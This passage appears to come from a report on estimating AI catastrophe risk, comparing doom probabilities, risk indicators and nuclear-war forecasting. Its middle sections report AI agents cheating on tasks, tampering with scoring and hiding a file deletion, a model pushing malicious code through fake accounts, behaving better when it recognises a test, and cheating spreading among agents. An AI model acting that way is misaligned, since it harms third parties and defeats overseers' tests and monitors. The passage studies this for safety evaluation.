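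Errors in the other direction are also easy to find. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. He probably treated the stages as too independent, and people may make the same mistake with the steps to an AI catastrophe. People may also assume that the future will resemble the past, or avoid frightening information. titotal claims only that the errors are huge, not that they are mostly in one direction. In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

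Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons the estimates may be too high but deliberately leave out reasons they may be too low. They find the omitted reasons less persuasive, and they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for politics, but a list that omits one side can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

### Whether evidence could correct them

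In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the mistake. Cosmos Institute contrasts this with a person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30%. Either outcome would be consistent with that estimate. The same is true of any single forecast of a ceasefire, but a forecaster makes hundreds of such forecasts, which observers can check as a group.

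*Not Even Wrong* accepts that AI may be dangerous but recommends testing narrower claims that could be proven false, such as a prediction that a certain training method will produce deceptive behaviour. The results of such tests are hard to convert into a probability of extinction. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had models that connected hospital data to the death rate, and could check them against actual deaths. No comparable model connects a laboratory result about deceptive AI to human extinction.

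Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the level of risk. Suppose one theory predicts that AI will eventually destroy humanity but gives a 98% chance that next year will be safe, while a rival theory predicts permanent safety. Someone who starts out considering the theories equally likely will still have 49.5% confidence in the first after a safe year. This is central to the mathematical argument in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* that even ideal reasoners could disagree indefinitely. More informative events can divide people further. If an AI system finds a great many software flaws, one group may raise its estimate of the risk because it concludes that capability is outrunning control, while another lowers its estimate because it expects the shock to produce better regulation.

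A reader of *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* objected that people can forecast an unprecedented event from ordinary knowledge. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still recognise the danger if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. The author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens would share a theory of how it moves, but replied that people disagree about the mechanisms by which AI might cause harm. This describes the present dispute well but doesn't show that the dispute must last. Researchers can test many of the assumptions about mechanisms, and people might come to agree about those.

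The essay's remedy is for opponents to agree beforehand on an early sign of catastrophe and on which way it should move their estimates. One of the best signs that participants in the 2023 debate found would have narrowed the gap between typical opponents' estimates by only about a twentieth, so a useful early warning would need many such signs.

### Acting without an agreed number

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Readers will interpret that word very differently. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk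 at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But because she gave a number, her listeners could at least see the size of the disagreement.

Stating beliefs as numbers also makes inconsistencies easier to spot, as one of Hickman's own examples happens to show. A sceptic puts the risk at one in a million but gives a 1% chance to a severe AI-enabled cyberattack, which would raise their estimate to one in 1,000. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 contributes one in 100,000 by itself, ten times the sceptic's total. The inconsistency would have been hard to notice if the sceptic had called the risk "remote" and the attack "worrying".

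Hickman also argues that repeated forecasts can track a changing situation. On Metaculus, the pooled probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while news articles contradicted each other. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a repeated tournament might give different numbers, and Hickman answers that forecasts are supposed to change as the situation does. She is right if the changes reflect new evidence, but a different group of participants could also produce them. People forecasting the invasion could also watch troop movements, and they found out within weeks whether they were right. Hickman hopes that forecasters' accuracy on short-run AI questions will show whose views to trust, but in the 2022 tournament that accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run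 risk.

Another reply is that unreliable estimates are no more reason to think the risk is small than to think it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay appeared, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

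A government can't avoid the question by waiting for better estimates, because waiting is also a policy. Suppose a rule would cost $20 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that the government values at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above

$20 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.2%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below the threshold at which the rule is worth its cost. Here the exact estimate hardly matters, since the 2022 superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% are both well above that threshold. If the rule cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and the disagreement would matter because the two estimates would fall on opposite sides of it. *High-level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends finding such thresholds first and refining an estimate only if doing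 so could change the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the risk as an input for calculating how much a society should pay to remove it, without trying to predict the risk itself.

The calculation assumes that the rule reduces the risk. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that limiting advanced AI to a few companies could make catastrophes more likely, by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. If a rule might do harm, even a high estimate of the risk wouldn't justify it. Malcolm Sharpe, another reader of the original essay, added that nobody has defined what the risk would be if people took no precautions, because making AI controllable is part of making a useful product. But climate scientists can describe a world without climate policy. These are serious objections to using a single probability of doom in policy, but they apply equally to a confident claim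 that restrictions would increase the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that work under many assumptions, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest looking for precautions that work across plausible conditions when nobody can estimate the probability precisely. Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed figure for the next one, and recommends cheap, reversible measures and a mixture of approaches. Such policies need less precise estimates, but somebody must still decide how much to spend on them. Jackson and colleagues find that purely qualitative work on catastrophic risk is hard to use for setting limits or comparing precautions.

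Some choices can't be made robust. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends cautiously promoting open models, and concedes that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who accepts that trade-off is relying on an estimate of the risk, because they are judging, perhaps correctly, that superintelligence is unlikely enough or far enough away to justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policymakers to ignore averages from simple surveys of researchers, but surveys have continued to produce figures for use in policy. Two years later, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, called a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk, though its experts had no more past cases to work from than anyone else.

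### Separating belief from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for that information separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

- Only one side definitely has a star, so your evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
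- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Only two sides definitely have no star, so the other four could all have one. Lohn calls this 4/6 the plausibility of a star.

Lohn writes the evidence as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). Belief and plausibility therefore differ by I, which is 3/6 for the die.

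The worried group in the 2023 debate began with a median of 25%, which could describe very different states of knowledge. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] means that the experts know everything relevant and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] means that they know almost nothing, and a quarter of what they do know points to catastrophe. Both give a probability of 25%, but the plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. A government might prepare for a known danger in the first case and pay for research in the second.

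The two sides in that debate might agree about the evidence for catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Both have a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, and they disagree only about the evidence for safety. Nobody has asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs in catastrophe differed too.

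In these terms, the risk from AI could rise in several ways. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Research multiplies the evidence on each side by five | 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| New evidence of danger appears | 0.03, 0.09, 0.88 | 3% | 91% | 25% |
| A reason for reassurance fails | 0.01, 0.04, 0.95 | 1% | 96% | 20% |

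In the second row, people have learned a lot but the probability hasn't changed, so a survey that collected only probabilities would miss what they learned. The last row might describe someone who was reassured by the belief that AI couldn't break into a well-defended network without help, and then read the results of the Zero Energy test. Their probability doubles although they have no new evidence that a catastrophe will happen. Someone who says the risk is rising could therefore be asked whether they have found evidence of danger or lost evidence of safety.

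The probability in the table depends on how Lohn's formula treats ignorance. The formula leaves ignorance out and calculates the probability from the rest. Another simple rule would split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Under that rule, the die's probability would be 5/12 instead of 1/3, and the second of the two triplets behind 25% would give almost 50%. When there is very little evidence, the choice of rule can affect the probability more than the evidence does.

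Combining experts' estimates requires even more judgement. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. An analyst must first decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence in safety. If they represent confidence in safety, the experts partly contradict each other, and the analyst must also choose how to handle the conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest.

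| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in safety | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Confidence in safety | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The same two statements can therefore support a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Dempster's rule is standard, but *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) notes that it can give counterintuitive results when sources strongly conflict, as they do about AI. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, their agreement should count for less, and Lohn uses a different method, closer to averaging.

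Lohn acknowledges most of this. The three numbers still come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, and experts have had less practice at stating belief than at stating probability. Lohn aims to communicate risk better rather than measure it more accurately, and in practice recommends only that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would provide the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor want from forecasters. But they would not settle whether a government faced with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% should act on the first and wait for evidence of danger, or act on the second and demand evidence of safety.

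## Whether capability scores and incident counts measure risk

A government that waits for evidence of danger has to decide what would count as evidence. The usual indicators include test scores, counts of software flaws and reports of misbehaving AI systems. People on both sides of the debate over whether the risk is rising usually cite an indicator whose trend supports their view.

An indicator of risk is valid if it rises and falls because the risk does. But it can also rise for other reasons. When hospitals test more people for a disease, for example, recorded cases go up even if the disease isn't spreading.

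### Between a test score and a catastrophe

An AI system may do very well on a test of some dangerous skill, but several other things must also happen before a catastrophe:

- Somebody dangerous gets access to the system, or the system itself has the tools and permissions to act.
- The user wants to do harm, or the system pursues aims that its makers never intended.
- Safeguards such as refusals and monitoring fail.
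- The attempt overcomes real-world obstacles, such as scarce materials or alert defenders.
- For an existential catastrophe, humanity also fails to recover.

A capability score measures none of these. If a new system is ten times as likely to succeed at an attack, but better safeguards let through only a twentieth as many attempts, the risk from that kind of attack halves even though the score rises.

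Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. If a catastrophe requires a certain ability and every system reliably fails the test for it, the catastrophe can't happen by that route for now. A pass removes that reassurance but doesn't show whether the other conditions for catastrophe are met. The simulated-network results of 2026 were a warning of this kind about hacking. Once systems have the necessary ability, further gains, such as a longer time horizon, are harder to interpret.

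Capability scores can be misleading even as measures of ability. Sienicki and Sienicki note that tests may leave out the tools and permissions a system has in real use, so a system that fails a test may still be able to do the task in practice. Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), AI models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of hacking tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

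### The capability-control gap

The claim that AI is outrunning safeguards has a compact form in Sienicki and Sienicki:

G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. The capability-control gap, G, is the difference between the two, so a claim about G needs evidence about control as well as capability.

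Capability and control have no common scale, so the choice of units can determine which one appears to be pulling ahead. Suppose an index of capability rises from 40 to 60 while an index of control rises from 30 to 45. Capability's lead appears to grow from 10 to 15. If the control index used units half the size, it would rise from 60 to 90, and control would appear to extend its lead from 20 to 30. Putting both indices on a scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because a tenth of one scale still needn't match a tenth of the other.

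Sienicki and Sienicki treat the equation as a way to organise questions and give no value for G. To subtract the terms properly, an analyst would have to express capability as the demand it places on a particular safeguard. For software security, for example, one could subtract the number of serious flaws that developers fix each month from the number that AI finds. But the analyst would need many such comparisons, and averaging them could hide a fatal weakness. For example, an average could make a laboratory with excellent monitoring look partly safe even if it had no way to shut its systems down.

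Even a proper measurement of G would not show whether control was adequate, because that depends on the current levels of capability and control rather than on how fast they are changing. Control can still be adequate while capability is growing faster than it is, and it can already be inadequate when capability stops growing.

### Software flaws

The number of recorded software flaws indicates exposure, meaning how many openings attackers could use. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

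The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4% while the total number of flaws doubled, so the number of exploited flaws doubled too. The figures imply about 670 exploited flaws for 2025, and VulnCheck had listed 1,363 for 2026 with seven weeks of the year left.

A different catalogue shows a smaller rise. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by Cisco's security researchers. Published flaws had risen 105% in a year, but additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks had risen only 37%. On those figures, the ratio of these additions to published flaws fell by a third.

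Both shares have problems. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now register flaws, which adds to the records without making attacks more common, so the exploited share may look too low. The delay before exploitation can have the same effect. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of the year, so about 40% of the November total was less than 11 weeks old. Many of the new flaws that attackers will eventually exploit have probably not been exploited yet.

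Even an exact count of exploited flaws would not give the damage, which is roughly

damage = exploited flaws × victims per flaw × loss per victim

Attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 100,000. If the number of exploited flaws doubles but faster patching cuts the number of victims per flaw by two-thirds, total damage falls by a third.

The number of recorded flaws may even rise while the risk falls. Many of the flaws had been in software for years, and developers can fix a flaw only after somebody finds it. Microsoft published 975 security advisories in September and 1,415 in October, but attackers had already exploited only three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. A record year for discoveries could leave software safer if users install the fixes in time.

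The order of events gives the indicator some support. Microsoft's advisories began to surge in June. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. AI-assisted attacks then rose from September, though the attackers used familiar weaknesses. Discoveries and attacks may both have risen because AI got better and cheaper. If so, a count of new flaws would stop tracking attacks once researchers had worked through the old software.

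### How often AI agents cheat

How AI agents behave bears more directly on the fear that people will lose control of AI than what the agents can do. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from across the range.

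| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The model that cheated least also took over the Zero Energy network fastest, so conduct doesn't necessarily get worse as capability grows. Small differences in the table mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Good conduct on one test doesn't guarantee good conduct on another. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read while working.

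It is less clear whether cheating on a routine task indicates anything about the risk of catastrophe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that it does. Anthropic found some evidence for this in August, when models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The inference from a low cheating rate to safety is weaker.

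Agents increasingly work in groups, and a cheating rate measured on single agents can be accurate and still badly underestimate how much a group will cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each agent in such a network had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and the others could then copy it.

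How much harm agents cause also depends on how many are at work and what they can do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the AI Security Institute has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

A falling rate of detected cheating may also mean that evaluators are missing more of it. The AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the results as minimums. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes its figures as what its current tool detects. For example, if a model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of cases, the recorded rate is 8%. If its successor cheats in 12% of runs but hides it better, so that the monitor catches 40% of cases, the recorded rate falls to 4.8% although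 cheating has become more common.

### The July 2026 incident

Incidents seem like better evidence than tests because something has gone wrong. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

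The institute had run the test 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. The other models therefore took such action in one of their combined 79 runs.

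These figures can't be applied to ordinary use because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. It no longer allows internet access by default in these tests, so similar incidents should become rarer even if the models behave no better.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later came across records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January, seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

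Public reports are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints from users about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe and 40.7% negligible. The site labels them "Reports, not verified events". The number of complaints would grow with the number of users even if the agents' behavior didn't change.

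### Tests that AI models recognise

The institute's researchers replayed the incident in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). A model uses a summary of earlier work to continue a long task. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

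When given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in three runs out of 25. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor indicator of what it will do during a difficult task.

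The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. That could be a real improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may be partly because the model was more aware that it might be in a safety test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

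Measured rates of misbehaviour can fall from one model to the next solely because the newer model recognises more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises one test in ten, evaluators measure a rate of 18%. If an otherwise identical successor recognises nine in ten, they measure 2%. Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising a test, but it may recognise one without showing it.

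Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated characters, often on poor grounds. It took one file in the project as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use AI assistants also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misbehaviour in a test seriously even when the model says that nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

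### Acting before or after proof

Sceptics are right that recorded harm from AI is still small compared with a global catastrophe. That would be strong evidence of low risk if the risk came from many moderate accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose ordinary AI incidents cost $10 billion a year, and there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The disaster then adds $50 billion to the expected yearly cost, five times as much as the ordinary incidents, but there is a 95% chance that it won't happen in a given decade. If its probability doubled, the expected cost would nearly double too, yet there would still be a 90% chance that recorded harm stayed flat for ten years.

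The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem for governments the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on early signs may adopt precautions that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late.

How long a government should wait depends on how good its indicators are. Let q be the chance that a danger is real, w the chance that proof of a real danger comes too late, c the cost of a precaution that would remove the danger, and D the cost of the disaster. Acting now always costs c. Waiting costs c if proof of a real danger comes in time, and D if it comes too late. Acting now is cheaper on average if

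q × w × D > c × (1 − q + q × w)

With q at 10% and w at 20%, a government should act now if the disaster would cost more than 46 times as much as the precaution. If better indicators cut w to 1%, that threshold rises to about 900 times. Reliable early warning is therefore valuable to people on both sides, since it makes waiting safer for those who dislike precautions. The calculation assumes that the precaution works, which is disputed.

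### A record that would settle the question

To find out whether an indicator is valid, researchers would need to track both the indicator and later harm for several years. Evaluators would have to choose their tests in advance and run the same ones on each new model with its public safeguards on. Developers would have to report the number of serious incidents per million hours of use and search for incidents equally hard every year. An independent party, perhaps insurers, would have to record the losses.

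Researchers could then check whether models that cheat more in tests also cause more incidents in use. With Gray Swan's 20 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. They could also check whether the indicator rises before the harm does. The most useful cases would be models that developers had trained to cheat less. If incidents in use also fell, cheating in tests would probably share a cause with the harm. If only the test results improved, the indicator would no longer track the harm.

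Nobody has such a record yet, mainly because developers don't publish how much their agents are used or how often they fail. A few years of data could show which indicators predict common harms such as break-ins and deleted files. Whether those indicators also predict a catastrophe depends on whether the same failures would cause it. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control would do very well on the tests and cause few, if any, recorded incidents before then.

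## How nuclear war forecasting compares

Most of the evidence about nuclear war also comes from events that did not happen. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since. Analysts have spent decades trying to estimate the chance that one will, so nuclear war is the best available test of whether anyone can forecast a rare, human-caused catastrophe.

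### What 81 years without a nuclear attack can show

If the annual risk of a nuclear attack were a constant h, the chance of 81 years without one would be (1 − h)^81. That chance drops below 5% once h exceeds about 3.6%, so the record rules out a higher constant risk at 95% confidence. It sets no lower limit, because the record would be the same if a nuclear attack were impossible.

The rule of succession uses the record to estimate the annual risk as 1/(n + 2) after n years without the event. It starts by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For 81 years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2%. A common alternative starts by giving more weight to risks near 0 and 100%, and its estimate is 0.6%. Even after 81 years, the starting assumption changes the estimate by a factor of two.

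People also disagree about what to count. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters in its 2022 tournament counted zero, one or two relevant events in 77 years. Some treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single event, and others left them out because neither bombing came close to killing a tenth of humanity. Some excluded the whole Second World War as exceptional. One team noted that these choices could change an estimate tenfold or more.

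The record is even less informative about trends, because it depends only on the total risk over the period, not on when the risk occurred.

| Annual risk since 1945 | Chance of 81 years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 44% |
| 0.1% for 71 years, then 10% for ten years | 32% |
| 3% for 40 years, then 0.1% for 41 years | 28% |

The history that people remember would be quite likely whether the risk had stayed steady, risen a hundredfold or fallen thirtyfold, so nobody could tell from that history alone whether the world had recently become much more dangerous.

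Humanity's survival so far also can't show which estimate of extinction risk is right, because anyone around to check will find that humanity survived. Suppose one theory implies a 1% annual risk of extinction through nuclear war and another implies 0.01%. Humanity's chance of surviving 81 years is 44% under the first and 99% under the second, but observers would find that humanity had survived under either, so this finding doesn't favour the lower figure. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, argue that allowing for this raises the estimate above what the historical frequency suggests. Philosophers disagree about how far to take this reasoning. The problem matters much less for a war that kills ten million people, because billions would survive to record it.

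### The National Academies' study

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which the US Congress requested in its defence legislation for 2020, describes seven ways a nuclear war could start. A state might attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, or because it expects to be attacked at any moment. A conventional war might escalate, or a third party might draw two nuclear powers into a conflict. A launch could also be accidental, unauthorised or the result of false information.

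These routes are hard to assess separately because they affect each other. A false alarm is more dangerous during a war than in quiet times. A defence against one kind of attack may also lead an enemy to choose another. Analysts have hardly any past cases to learn from, so they often have to rely on expert opinion alone. The National Academies note that, unlike weather models, models of nuclear risk have almost no data to be calibrated against.

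The committee therefore doubted that a single figure for the overall risk would help policymakers much. It thought risk analysis was more valuable for smaller questions, such as how reliable a country's stockpile is, or whether a border detector would register a given level of radiation. It also found that comparing the risks of different options may help decision makers more than absolute estimates, though analysts usually need an absolute estimate to begin the comparison.

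One method the committee considered worth investigating estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. Martin Hellman, an engineer, starts with figures that are clearly wrong. A risk of 1% a day is too high, since the world would be unlikely to last the year, and a risk of one in a million per year seems to him too low. He then narrows the range by a factor of ten at a time until he can't easily rule out what remains, and ends at roughly 1% a year. The rule of succession gives a similar figure, but the two estimates are not independent, because Hellman also uses his knowledge of the historical record.

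The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that few US officials assess the overall risk of nuclear war. An exception is US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. It keeps a qualitative assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail against each nuclear-armed adversary. Staff update the assessments daily, and the commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary. The assessments leave out accidental launches, minor conflicts and new technologies such as AI. Other agencies either didn't know about them or dismissed them.

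### Scenario models and near misses

Scenario models divide the path to nuclear war into steps, as Carlsmith did for AI catastrophe. Baum and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in two groups. In six of them, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and decides to strike first. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and retaliates against nothing. The total yearly rate of nuclear war is

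λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, P_T is the chance that such a threat does so, λ_F is the yearly rate of false beliefs about a nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch. Suppose serious threats arise every five years and 1% of them lead to war, while false beliefs arise every ten years and 2% lead to a launch. The rate is then 0.4% a year. All four quantities tend to rise in a crisis, when states have more disputes and leaders are readier to believe an alarm.

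Only some of the inputs to Hellman's model of another Cuban missile crisis come from the historical record. He used that record to estimate that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that a third of them become crises. He had no record of how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that leads to full-scale war, so he assumed a probability between 10% and 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a 0.02% to 0.5% yearly risk of full-scale war from such a crisis.

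The inputs Hellman took from history are no more certain than the ones he guessed. He counted only three events that could have started a crisis, one of which did. Three events in about 50 years are compatible with a true rate of 0.01 to 0.18 a year, and one crisis from three events is compatible with a true share of 1% to 91% of such events starting a crisis. Baum and colleagues think he should have used ranges for these quantities too.

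Near misses provide more data about the early steps. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, of which only the Second World War ended in nuclear war. In another, in 1979, a technician loaded a training tape that simulated an attack into a working US warning computer. If each of the other 59 incidents had carried an independent 5% chance of nuclear war, there would have been only about a 5% chance of avoiding it every time, so the average chance was probably lower. But the record doesn't show whether the average was 1%, which would imply a risk of about 0.8% a year, or 0.01%, which would imply less than 0.01% a year.

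Baum and colleagues decline to give a probability for this reason. Some historians think that many of the incidents nearly led to war, while others think none did. Estimates differ even for the best-studied incident, the Cuban missile crisis. According to Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, President Kennedy thought during the crisis that the chance of war was between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in 100. When they made these estimates, neither man knew that a Soviet submarine might have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and historians still dispute how close it came.

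A count of near misses is also a poor guide to the trend. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the people involved have reasons to underreport them. Governments keep some incidents secret for decades, so recent years may look safer than they were. Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open about them.

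### What the forecasters said

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, with answers from 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Each expert had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on this survey and a later one about policy.

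The median expert said 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%, or about 0.05% a year. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median member of the public said 10%.

Earlier surveys of experts can't show whether the risk has changed, because each asked about a different event.

| Year and number of experts | Event | Median | Per year |
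|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (11) | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 (79) | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 (12) | Deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2024 (110) | Over ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

Scouras notes that the answers behind the 2005 median ranged from 0 to 100%. The ten years passed without an attack, which disproved only the answers of 100%.

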